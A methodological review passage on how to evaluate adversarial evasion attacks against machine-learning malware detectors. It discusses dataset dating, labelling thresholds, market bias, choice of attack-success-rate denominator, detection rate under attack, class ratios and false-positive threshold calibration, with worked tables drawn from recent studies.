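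Transcendent dates its samples by when they were created, and APIGraph by when they were first submitted to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the Transcendent dataset with its original sampling procedure, three times from AndroZoo as it stood when the original researchers sampled it and three times as it stood in May 2025. The newer versions contained more malware from already known families in the test years 2017 and 2018. Old malware keeps resurfacing with its original creation date, so a dataset sampled by that date depends on when the researcher samples it.

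Third-party dates can be a poor guide to when an app was published. For about 430,000 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2023, Chow and colleagues compared the upload dates with the other two kinds, allowing for a delay between them. For malware from 2023, VirusTotal's dates followed the upload timeline no better than randomly chosen later dates did, and AndroZoo's download dates were only 10% closer than random ones. They therefore recommend publication dates. These also suit most evaluations, because a store has to judge an app when the developer uploads it. Windows programs have no central market, so an evaluator may have to use VirusTotal's dates and accept that some programs will be out of order in the split.

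**Training year.** On Transcendent, MalScan beats Drebin by 0.83 to 0.80 when both train on 2017 and are tested on 2018, but it loses by 10 to 33 points in the three earlier pairs of years. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They propose moving the training and test windows forward together, repeating the test at each position, and reporting the mean AUT with its standard deviation. Drebin then scores 0.72 ± 0.06 and MalScan 0.56 ± 0.16. *REPLICANT* applies the idea to attacks by averaging over detectors trained on 2021 and on 2022. Testing two years can expose a fluke, but two are too few to estimate how much results usually vary.

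**App market.** Benign apps and malware should come from the same market. To show why, Chow and colleagues drew 60,000 apps from Google Play and from smaller markets and trained detectors on different mixtures. They did not split these apps by date, because each period would have held too few of them. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
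| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | The same mixture | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | The opposite mixture | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The detectors in the last two rows were trained in the same way. They had largely learned to recognise where an app came from, so they appear to detect malware very well unless the test data reverses the link between an app's source and whether it is malware.

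APIGraph has almost exactly the mixture that scores 0.90. Nearly all of its benign apps were on Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a repository for malware samples, and only 10% was on Google Play. Transcendent is less lopsided, with 95% of its benign apps and 49% of its malware on Google Play. In the experiment, Drebin scored 12 points higher with the artificial mixture than with Google Play alone. The gap between the two datasets is 16 points, so market is probably the largest single cause, although an experiment on newly sampled apps can't measure its exact share.

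Researchers usually label an app benign if no VirusTotal engine flags it and malicious if at least a threshold number do. They discard the apps in between, known as grayware. APIGraph uses a threshold of 15 and Transcendent uses 4. A higher threshold leaves malware that more engines recognise, which is presumably easier for a machine-learning detector to recognise too.

Yet the threshold explains little of the difference in results between these two datasets. HCC, trained on data from 2014 and tested on data up to 2018, has an AUT of 0.84 on APIGraph and 0.46 on Transcendent. When Chow and colleagues imitated APIGraph with a threshold of 4, the AUT was still 0.83. When they imitated Transcendent with a threshold of 15, it rose only to 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 2 made more difference on APIGraph, where the AUT fell to 0.77 for the whole test and 0.68 for its last 18 months.

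**Dataset size.** Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of AndroZoo would take their three servers almost three years, so every study works with a sample. Chow and colleagues calculate a minimum sample size from the margin of error, separately for malware and benign apps. They then add benign apps until malware makes up 10%. For Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, this gives 196,450 apps, of which 19,645 are malware. An earlier method that samples both classes together needed 26,947 apps, but only 206 of them were malware, and Drebin's mean AUT on that sample was 0.09. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the larger sample may still lack rare malware families.

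Few existing datasets meet these standards. Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets. Seven were tested on more than one split by time, seven used a threshold of two detections, and none came with a reason for its size. Forty of the 42 violated at least three of the five recommendations. The datasets predate the recommendations, so the violations reflect common practice more than carelessness.

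### How labelling changes the attack success rate

Chow and colleagues studied detectors without attackers and left the effect of dataset bias on attack evaluations to future work. *REPLICANT* provides a first measurement of this effect for the labelling threshold. It reports a black-box comparison on a dataset with a threshold of two antivirus detections, then on a version with a threshold of four. The attacks, the permitted changes and the limit of twenty queries stayed the same. The table gives the mean ASR over all combinations of surrogate and target.

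| Attack | Two detections | Four detections |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 94.1% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 65.2% | 83.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 82.0% |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 78.2% |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 81.8% |

The paper gives two causes. One is a change in which malware is attacked. *REPLICANT* attacks only malware that every detector in the comparison already catches. Malware with at least four detections is easier to recognise, so the detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 46.9% of such malware from 2022, compared with 63.8% under the lower threshold. More apps therefore qualify for the attack. The added apps probably include many that the detectors only narrowly catch, and a small change is enough to get those past the detectors. This would raise the attack's success rate, which a larger test set alone would not do.

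The other cause is that the surrogate learns from cleaner and more recognisable malware. This makes it a better classifier and a better stand-in for the target, so attacks prepared on it transfer more often.

The random baseline helps to separate the two. It picks changes without using a surrogate's scores, so a better surrogate can't help it, yet its ASR rose by 22 points. REPLICANT's ASR had less room to rise and went up by 15 points. Changes in the detectors and in the malware under attack must therefore explain much of the increase. The higher threshold also shrinks the apparent benefit of learning, as REPLICANT's lead over random choice falls from 19 points with two detections to 12 with four.

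A strict threshold thus makes the same kind of detector look better before an attack and worse during one. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two detections, because a threshold of four discards more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags. *McNdroid* requires four to reduce labelling errors, which is a reasonable concern because an app with two detections may be benign, in which case a detector that passes it is correct. However, *ThreatIntel-Andro* (2025) reports that even when several automated tools agreed on a label, it was wrong 34.1% of the time when compared with expert labels. The paper focuses largely on identifying variants and their lineage, so the error rate for labelling apps simply as malicious or benign may be lower.

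An evaluator can avoid relying on one threshold by reporting the ASR at both two and four detections. *McNdroid* makes this possible by publishing the raw number of detections for each app. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, so they stopped at 2023 when sampling apps in 2025. A test set should have settled labels. In a training set, however, they give the detector a small advantage that a real defender would not have had, because nobody training a detector in January 2015 knew the final verdict on an app from December 2014.

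### Choosing among current datasets

Chow and colleagues published the first sample drawn by their method as Hypercube. *REPLICANT* uses a version extended to 2024. *LAMDA* (2025) and *McNdroid* cover much longer periods. According to *LAMDA*, studying drift requires this longer coverage because older datasets such as Drebin's span too few years and malware families.

| Dataset | Years | Apps | Date used | Detections required |
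|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 2012–2018 | 320,001 | First submission to VirusTotal | 15 |
| Transcendent | 2014–2018 | 259,230 | Creation | 4 |
| Hypercube, as in *REPLICANT* | 2021–2024 | 224,965 | Upload to Google Play | 2 |
| *LAMDA* | 12 years | 1,008,381 | Download by AndroZoo | 4 |
| *McNdroid* | 2013–2025, without 2015 | 858,859 | Submission date from AndroZoo | 4 |

KronoDroid, the source of the apps in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, reaches back further than any of these, from 2008 to 2020.

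Hypercube is the best choice for estimating how an attack would fare against a detector for Google Play today, because it has the most suitable dates, a single market and a fixed malware share of 10%. Its drawback is its short span, which lets a detector trained on 2021 apps age by only three years. *McNdroid* allows a gap of twelve years, but it includes a larger share of malware than many detectors encounter in use, so that every year has enough malicious apps. An evaluator who wants a realistic estimate of precision from it would have to remove some malware from the test set.

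*McNdroid* also leaves out apps for a reason unrelated to sampling. It includes only apps for which static features, sandbox behaviour and a function call graph could all be obtained, which reduced about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. Malware that resists unpacking or doesn't run properly in a sandbox is more likely to be missing, and an attacker's modified apps might resemble such malware.

The choice of dataset also depends on the type of attack. *McNdroid* comes with extracted features, which are enough for a feature-space attack, but a problem-space attack needs the apps themselves. Chow and colleagues publish Hypercube as a list of file hashes, which researchers can use to get the apps from AndroZoo.

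In a long dataset, an earlier period can be a harder test than the last year, as the results in *McNdroid* show. *McNdroid* trained detectors on 2013 apps and tested them on three later periods. The F1 scores below, in percent, are for LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees.

| Test period | Static features only | Best combination of feature types |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
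| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 39.7 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 47.9 |

With combined features, the detector scored 8 points higher on the later apps than on those from 2016 and 2017. The researchers tested six types of classifier with these features, and two improved on the later apps while four got worse. Scores also vary widely from year to year and run to run, with standard deviations of 27 to 29 points for the combined features in the two later periods. The improvement is therefore not firm evidence that the later apps were easier, but it is reason enough to test an attack in every available year instead of only the most distant one.

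## Deciding which malware counts in the success rate

Once the data are split by date, each test period contains some malware that the detector catches before the attack and some that it misses. Researchers usually calculate the attack success rate (ASR) over only the malware it catches. *PhantomCall* (2026), which describes an attack on Windows malware detectors, also does this and calls ASR the most commonly used metric for such attacks. Including the malware that the detector already misses would count the detector's own failures as successes for the attack.

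### Counting all malware instead

Some researchers use a different denominator. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides the number of evasions by the total number of files submitted to the classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) defines ASR as the proportion of malware misclassified as benign. Under that definition, a program that the detector already missed before the attack would count as a success.

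*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) also divides by all malware, but calls the result an evasion rate. The attack adds entries to the list of Windows functions that a program imports. The table shows the results of adding 20 functions. The last column converts the published rates into ASRs, assuming the detector still misses the malware it missed before the attack.

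| How the attacker chooses the functions | Share of all malware that passes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No functions added | 13% | – |
| At random | 13% | Under 1% |
| The most common ones in a chosen type of benign software | 31% | 21% |
| With a trained neural network | 70% | 66% |

Random additions have almost no effect, but 13% of the malware still evades the detector because it missed about that much without them. Counting these samples as successes overstates the attack's effect, and the overstatement grows with drift. If a detector misses half of all new malware, an attack that has no effect will still have an evasion rate of 50%.

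### How drift changes the denominator

Counting only detected malware avoids this error, but the ASR then leaves out the malware that detectors miss without an attack, and that share grows as the detectors age. In *REPLICANT*, detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 35.6% of other malware from 2021, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. On average, the denominator therefore includes about 64 of every 100 malicious apps from 2021 but only 5 from 2024. The paper's attack had a mean ASR of 95.4% on the 2024 malware. A reader who sees only that figure would attribute the detectors' failures to the attack, although the detectors missed 95% of the malware without it.

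Excluding the malware that a detector misses also changes the kind of malware in the denominator, because a detector tends to keep catching programs that resemble its training data. *PhantomCall* trained one of its detectors on programs from 2024 and attacked malware from 2025 that this detector caught. Between 95% and 97% of the attacked programs belonged to families in the training data. The paper presents this as evidence that the two years are consistent, but it had already excluded the malware that the detector missed, which may have included many new families.

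This selection can raise or lower the ASR. If drift mainly removes malware that the detector only narrowly caught, the remaining programs have high scores and the ASR falls. If drift lowers every program's score, more of the remaining malware lies close to the threshold and the ASR rises. A change in ASR from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in the malware counted, even if the detector responds to the attack the same way.

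A stricter threshold also shrinks the ASR's denominator. *PhantomCall* tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, at two thresholds. At the looser one, MalConv detected 3,662 malicious files and the best ASR was 99.5%. At the stricter one, it detected only 559 and the ASR was 100%. The ASRs are almost the same, even though more than 3,000 of the files evaded MalConv without an attack at the stricter threshold.

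### The detection rate under attack

The detection rate under attack takes account of both the malware that the detector misses anyway and the malware that evades it. Suppose a test set has $N$ malicious programs. Without an attack, the detector flags $\text{TPR} \times N$ of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If a share $q$ of malware authors use the attack, they modify $q \times \text{TPR} \times N$ of the flagged programs, and a fraction ASR of those evade detection. Subtracting the evasions and dividing by $N$ gives the rate, $D$:

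$$D = \text{TPR} - q \times \text{TPR} \times \text{ASR} = \text{TPR} \times (1 - q \times \text{ASR})$$

The table applies the formula to 100 malicious programs in each of two periods, with every author using the attack ($q = 1$). The numbers are invented.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ASR | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Missed without an attack | 5 | 50 |
| Detected at first, then evade | 38 | 15 |
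| Still detected ($D$) | 57 | 35 |
| Undetected in total | 43 | 65 |

The share of malware that gets through rose from 43% to 65%, even though the ASR fell from 40% to 30%. A graph of ASR alone would make it look as though the detector had become more robust.

Evaluators seldom know $q$, so they should report $D$ for several values of $q$. Setting $q = 1$ gives the lowest detection rate that this attack could cause. Dautartas and colleagues use this as their primary metric, which they call recall after the attack, and report that recall fell from 87% to 30% with 20 added functions. In the invented example, if only a tenth of malware authors use the attack, 8.8% of malware goes undetected in the early period and 51.5% in the later one, and nearly all of the later loss comes from drift.

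Strictly, $q$ is the share of malware authors who use the attack, counting only authors whose malware the detector would catch without it. This can be higher than the share among all authors, because those whose malware already evades the detector have little reason to modify it. If a detector catches half of all malware, and the 20% of authors who use the attack all wrote malware in that half, then $q$ is 40%.

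The formula assumes that malware the detector misses will still be missed after modification. Malware authors can ensure this by testing their programs against the detector first and modifying only those it catches. If they modify everything, they may make some of the missed programs detectable. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, collected 44,607 malicious Windows files, of which the detector EMBER caught 18,750. After modification, 98.4% of the caught files evaded it, so the formula gives a $D$ of 0.7% for $q = 1$. EMBER actually caught 7.5% of the modified files, because 3,001 that it had missed became detectable.

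The formula also requires an ASR that covers all the detected malware, including programs that the attack can't modify. *PhantomCall* excludes packed files, whose code is compressed or encrypted, and files without a suitable function call before measuring the ASR. This is reasonable for studying how the attack works, but an evaluator calculating $D$ should keep such files in the denominator and count them as failed attacks. Otherwise, $D$ will be too low.

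### Comparing detectors that catch different malware

EMBER caught 42% of the files that Košťál and Jureček collected, and a newer detector, EMBER2024, caught 97.6%. If a researcher attacked each detector on the malware that it caught, the ASR against EMBER would be based on about 18,750 files and the ASR against EMBER2024 on about 43,500. The additional files might be much easier or harder to disguise.

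An invented example shows how this can mislead. Out of 100 malicious programs, detector A catches 90, and detector B catches 50 of those 90. The attack gets 10 of the shared 50 past each detector. It also gets 28 of the other 40 past A, which had only narrowly caught them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 90 | 50 |
| Evade after it | 38 | 10 |
| ASR on the detector's own detections | 42% | 20% |
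| ASR on the 50 programs that both detect | 20% | 20% |
| Still detected, if every author attacks | 52 | 40 |

A and B are equally robust on the malware that both detect, although B looks twice as robust when each is judged by its own ASR. A also catches more malware under attack, since most of the programs that evaded only A were ones that B missed even before the attack.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, published in April 2026, Li, Akil and Bertino deal with this problem by attacking only the malware that every compared detector catches, which they call the common malware set. They compared nine versions of one detector, most of them hardened in different ways, over five months and at three thresholds, each set to allow a given false positive rate (FPR). The last three columns give the size of the common set.

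| Test month in 2024 | Malware collected | 0.5% FPR | 1% FPR | 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1,613 | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 1,337 | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 1,444 | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 1,210 | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 1,302 | 130 | 224 | 359 |

The sets range from 54 to 541 programs and average 275, about a fifth of a month's malware. The weakest detector largely determines their size, because they exclude any program it misses. In this study, the weakest detector caught 31.3% of unmodified malware on average, compared with 70.3% for the unhardened version.

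The weakest version also had the lowest ASR against an attack that modifies program files, at 3.2%, compared with 12.9% for the unhardened version. But even if every attack fails, it catches only 31.3% of malware. The unhardened version would catch less than that only if attacks succeeded on more than 55% of the malware it normally detects.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the common set contains only the most confidently detected malware. The ASR on it may therefore be lower than on the malware that a single detector catches. The difference depends on the attack. When *PhantomCall* kept only malware that the detector had rated at least 95% likely to be malicious, its best ASRs fell only slightly, from 85–100% to 84.5–100%. The ASR could fall much more for an attack that lowers the detector's scores by less.

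Adding a detector to a comparison can shrink the common set but can't enlarge it. If the set shrinks, the other detectors' ASRs may change even though those detectors and the attack are the same. For the same reason, ASRs from papers with different common sets aren't comparable. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the result for each program, so that others can recalculate the ASRs on a new common set.

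*REPLICANT* also attacks only malware that all its detectors catch, and it forms a new set for each feature space and each random repetition of the experiment. Detectors within a feature space can therefore be compared fairly. The mean ASRs of 98.8% with Drebin's features and 92.5% with RAMDA's come from different sets of malware, so differences between the apps could explain some of the gap.

The evaluator can use a common set to compare detectors within a period, but not to compare one period with another. The malware from 2022 and 2024 consists of different programs, and drift changes which of them the detectors catch. The evaluator needs TPR and $D$ to describe how a detector changes over time.

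### Uncertainty in small sets

If 7 of the 54 programs in the smallest set evade detection, the ASR is 13%. With so few programs, the attack's success rate on similar malware in general could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For $n$ attacked programs and a measured ASR of $\hat{p}$, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

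where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 7 evasions in 54, the interval is about 6% to 24%. For 70 in 541, which is also 13%, it is about 10% to 16%.

The Wilson interval is especially useful when an attack never succeeds. If none of 54 programs evades detection, the textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

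Testing the detectors on a common set also lets an evaluator compare results program by program. Suppose 7 of the 54 programs evade detector A and 3 evade detector B, with 2 evading both. Five programs then evade only A, and one evades only B. If the detectors were equally robust, a split of those six programs at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The ASRs of 13% and 6% are therefore weak evidence that B is better.

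Both calculations treat the programs as independent. Malware from one family often shares most of its code, so a single change may get many variants past the detector. If the 54 programs came from only ten families, the interval would be too narrow. An evaluator should report the number of families as well as programs.

The interval also leaves out the variation from retraining the attack and the detector. Dautartas and colleagues ran their experiment 20 times with different random starting values and about 100 malicious programs in the test set. With 20 added functions, the detection rate averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Drawing 100 programs at random would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so an interval from a single run would have been far too narrow.

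### Which rates to report

An evaluator who compares detectors should report the common-set ASR, each detector's own ASR and $D$ together, since each answers a different question.

| Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ASR on the common set | Which detector better resists this attack on malware that all of them catch? |
| ASR on a detector's own detections | If this detector catches a program, how likely is the attack to get it through? |
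| $D$, for stated values of $q$ | How much of all malware does this detector still catch when a share $q$ of authors attack? |

The evaluator should report each rate with the number of programs it is based on and the TPR on unmodified malware. Calculating $D$ requires the detector's own ASR. For detector A in the example, using the common-set ASR of 20% would give a detection rate under attack of 72%, but A actually catches 52%. Measuring each detector's own ASR means attacking everything it catches, which takes more computing time than attacking the common set. If that takes too long, the evaluator can attack a random sample of each detector's detections and report the interval.

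## Setting the class ratio and the detection threshold

The attack success rate (ASR) and the detection rate under attack ($D$) count only malware, so they leave out the benign programs that a detector wrongly flags. The harm from these false alarms depends on how common malware is. An evaluator therefore has to choose a realistic share of malware for the test set and a threshold that keeps false alarms at a level the defender could accept.

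### What the class ratio changes

Suppose an evaluator tests a detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs, then adds 8,000 benign ones. If the detector and its threshold stay the same, it catches the same malware and the attack gets the same programs past it, so the true positive rate (TPR), ASR and $D$ don't change. The false positive rate (FPR) stays about the same, although the larger sample gives a more precise estimate. Precision, F1 and accuracy (the share of all programs classified correctly) change because they combine results from both classes.

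Let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are malware. Under attack, the detector correctly flags a share $\pi D$ of all programs and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so

$$\text{precision under attack} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Replacing $D$ with TPR gives the precision without an attack. The FPR is the same in both cases because the attacker modifies only malware.

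If a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, and every malware author uses an attack with an ASR of 0.80, then $D$ is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

| Malware share | Precision, before → under attack | F1, before → under attack | Accuracy, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.30 | 0.945 → 0.585 |
| 10% | 0.91 → 0.67 | 0.90 → 0.28 | 0.981 → 0.909 |
| 1% | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.62 → 0.17 | 0.989 → 0.982 |

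When 50% of the programs are malware, precision barely falls during the attack, so the attack looks almost harmless. But if only 1% are malware, a detector that scans 10,000 programs raises 189 alerts before the attack, 90 of them for malware, and 117 alerts during it, 18 of them for malware.

The attack does the same damage in each row. The ratio of true to false alarms is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{\text{FPR}},$$

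and the attack divides it by five whatever the malware share. In the first row the ratio falls from 90:1 to 18:1, which hardly affects precision because nearly all alerts are still correct.

Accuracy is even less informative when malware is rare. With 10% malware, the detector misses 82% of malicious programs under attack but still has an accuracy of 0.909, compared with 0.90 for a detector that never flags anything.

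When nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than true ones. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy. In the last row, the FPR is only 1%, but more than half of the alarms are false even before the attack. The attack then removes true alarms and leaves all the false ones.

### Choosing a realistic share of malware

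TESSERACT's third constraint, after the two on dates, covers the class ratio. If $\delta$ is the average share of malware in the test data and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated share in real use, Kan and colleagues require

$$\delta \simeq \hat{\sigma}.$$

Estimates of $\hat{\sigma}$, the proportion of Android apps that are malware, vary by source. A large company in the industry put it at about 6%, the AndRadar measurement study at about 8%, and Google's 2017 security report at 6% to 10%. In the AndroZoo app archive, 16.3% of apps were malicious in 2023. The paper uses 10%, with individual months between 8% and 12%, and warns against treating that figure as a universal standard.

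These estimates come from different populations of apps, so they can differ. An evaluator can calculate precision for the whole range instead of relying on one estimate. In the example above, precision under attack is 0.53 if malware makes up 6% of apps and 0.78 if it makes up 16.3%. The calculation needs no further experiment as long as the proportions of malware and benign software change but the kinds of each do not.

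The share of malware can also lie far outside this range. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) considers company computers on which one in 1,000 new programs is malicious. At that share, the example detector would have a precision of 0.08 before the attack and 0.02 during it. In contrast, Kan and colleagues cite evidence that most software download events involve malware.

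Kan and colleagues randomly removed benign apps from their test set to show what happens when it contains too much malware. Recall (another name for TPR) stayed about the same, while precision and F1 rose. The table gives F1 scores from their study and, for MaMaDroid, from the original study by Pendlebury and colleagues. MaMaDroid detects malware by modeling which functions in an app call which others. In all the tests, the training apps predate the test apps.

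| Detector | Malware in training | F1 with 10% malware in the test | F1 with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The last row shows the largest effect, with MaMaDroid's F1 more than tripling without any change to the detector. Its creators reported an F1 of up to 0.99, which Pendlebury and colleagues trace to an experiment with 86% malware in both training and testing.

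A detector that flags every app is a useful baseline for these scores. Its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of apps that are malware. This gives 0.18 with 10% malware and 0.95 with 90%. On the 90% test set, Drebin and DeepDrebin score below this baseline, and MaMaDroid's best score is barely above it.

### How imbalance affects the ASR indirectly

The ASR is independent of the class ratio only once the detector and threshold are fixed. To see where the ratio can enter, suppose that an attack lowers the score of every malicious program by $e$. A detector with threshold $\tau$ then still catches the programs that originally scored at least $\tau + e$, so

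$$D(\tau) = \text{TPR}(\tau + e), \qquad \text{ASR}(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\text{TPR}(\tau+e)}{\text{TPR}(\tau)}.$$

The malware share $\pi$ does not appear in either formula. But the scores depend on the training data, and the evaluator may have chosen $\tau$ using data with a particular class ratio.

**The training ratio.** A detector trained on a larger share of malware flags more programs, both malicious and benign. Kan and colleagues varied this share when training Drebin and tested it on programs from the following four years, keeping malware at about 10% of the test set.

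| Malware in training | Benign apps flagged | Malware missed | Recall, averaged over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 0.39 |
| 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 0.75 |

The share of malware in the training set is a legitimate choice, unlike the share in the test set. Kan and colleagues give an algorithm that picks it to maximise F1, precision or recall on a validation period, subject to a limit on errors. An evaluator should still expect the choice to change the ASR, which could rise or fall. With a higher share, more of the malware will score well above the threshold, where a given edit is less likely to get it past the detector. But the detector will also catch some malware that it used to miss, and much of it will score just above the threshold, where it is easier to push back below.

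Adjusting the threshold after training may not undo the effect of the training class ratio. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that a new threshold only shifts the boundary between the classes, while retraining with a different ratio also changes its shape.

**Thresholds tuned for F1.** Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. Since F1 depends on the malware share, so does the chosen threshold. Here is an invented example with one detector and two possible thresholds:

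| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| F1 with 50% malware | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| F1 with 10% malware | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ASR | 60% | 40% |
| $D$, if every author attacks | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Two evaluators test the same attack on the same detector with the same malware, and their validation sets differ only in the number of benign programs. The evaluator with a balanced validation set picks the loose threshold and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, while the one whose validation set has 10% malware picks the strict threshold and reports 60%.

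Adversarial training usually adds evasions to the training data without adding matching benign programs. If a defender adds 10,000 evasions to a training set of 50,000 apps, 5,000 of them malicious, malware's share rises from 10% to 25%. The detector may then resist the attack partly because it has learned to recognise the attacker's changes and partly because it flags more programs of every kind.

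To separate the effect of the evasions from the effect of giving malware a larger share in training, an evaluator can train another detector with 10,000 additional unmodified malicious apps, or give the existing malware more weight. If this detector resists the attack almost as well as the hardened one, the evasions contributed little to the hardened detector's robustness.

Pooling several months into one ASR weights each month by its number of detected malicious programs. In the study by Li and colleagues, November accounts for 41% of the programs in the five common malware sets at an FPR of 0.5%. If the ASR were 30% in November and 10% in each of the other four months, the pooled ASR would be 18%, while the average of the monthly ASRs would be 14%.

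Enforcing a class ratio can make some months count for less than others. If an evaluator removes malware to keep its share at 10%, months with few benign programs are left with fewer malicious ones too. KronoDroid, the dataset used in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, varies from year to year in both size and class balance. Across all years, malware makes up 53% of its apps run on real devices and 45% of those run on emulators, so pooled precision and accuracy would reflect a far more balanced population than Android detectors usually face.

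Calculating each rate by period avoids the problem. If a single number is necessary, the evaluator should state the weight given to each period. Periods can be weighted equally to describe the typical month, or by their amount of malware to describe the typical malicious program.

### Calibrating the threshold on benign programs

A threshold set for a fixed FPR does not depend on the malware share, because FPR is calculated only from benign programs. The evaluator scores benign programs that the detector did not see in training, then picks the threshold that the desired fraction of them exceeds.

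*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on recognising adversarial inputs to neural networks, gives an exact version of this rule. For $n$ benign scores sorted from lowest to highest and a target FPR of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

and the detector flags a program that scores above it. With 9,999 benign programs and a target of 0.1%, $k$ is 9,990, which leaves nine programs above the threshold. With only 500 programs, $k$ would be 501. No such score exists, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the detector flags nothing. A target of 0.1% is too fine for a sample of that size.

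The rule keeps the FPR at or below $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, but any one set can be unlucky. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of benign programs needed to estimate an FPR of $p$ to within a relative error of $r$, with roughly 95% confidence:

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

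| Target FPR | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

If the measured false positive rate is 0.1% on 64,000 benign programs, the true rate could be between 0.075% and 0.125%. This uncertainty is one reason to collect many benign programs, even though they aren't used to calculate the attack success rate.

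Retraining usually changes a detector's scores, so a raw threshold of 0.9 can give a different FPR after an update. Berlin recalibrates each new version on benign data and converts its scores to a scale on which a given value always represents the same target FPR. In a test on credit card fraud, the achieved FPR was within 2.3% of the target, in relative terms, for targets from 0.1% to 10%. The test used a random split of the transactions, so it shows that the conversion works when the benign data don't change, but not how long a calibration lasts when they do.

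No single FPR suits every defender. *SEED* (2026), a study of detectors that keep learning from a limited number of labels, reports the TPR in successive periods at FPRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. An evaluator can report an attack's ASR and $D$ in the same way. If the attack stops as soon as a program evades the detector, the evaluator has to rerun it at each threshold.

### When benign software changes

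The guarantee in *A Few Large Shifts* requires past and future benign scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift in benign software breaks this condition. A threshold for an FPR of 0.1% depends on the highest-scoring thousandth of benign programs, so if a new development tool pushes one benign program in 200 above the threshold, the FPR rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Berlin's assumption that benign data stay "comparatively stable" while malicious data change quickly may well be true of benign software as a whole, but it doesn't rule out such a rise.

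Canale measured this on BODMAS, a timestamped collection of Windows programs. Canale trained the detector, a LightGBM classifier, on the first three months, set its threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on the training data, and then kept the threshold fixed. The last column shows the precision calculated from these results with the precision formula, for a malware share of 1%.

| Month | TPR | Achieved FPR | Precision with 1% malware |
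|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.95 |
| January 2020 | 0.985 | 0.35% | 0.74 |
| February 2020 | 0.986 | 0.62% | 0.62 |
| May 2020 | 0.976 | 0.05% | 0.95 |
| July 2020 | 0.962 | 0.06% | 0.94 |
| September 2020 | 0.962 | 0.10% | 0.91 |

The FPR in February was six times the target, but the TPR was the highest in the table, so an evaluator who looked only at malware would have called it the detector's best month. Canale also reports the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one. It never fell below 0.9986. It barely reflected the high FPR because it does not depend on any threshold.

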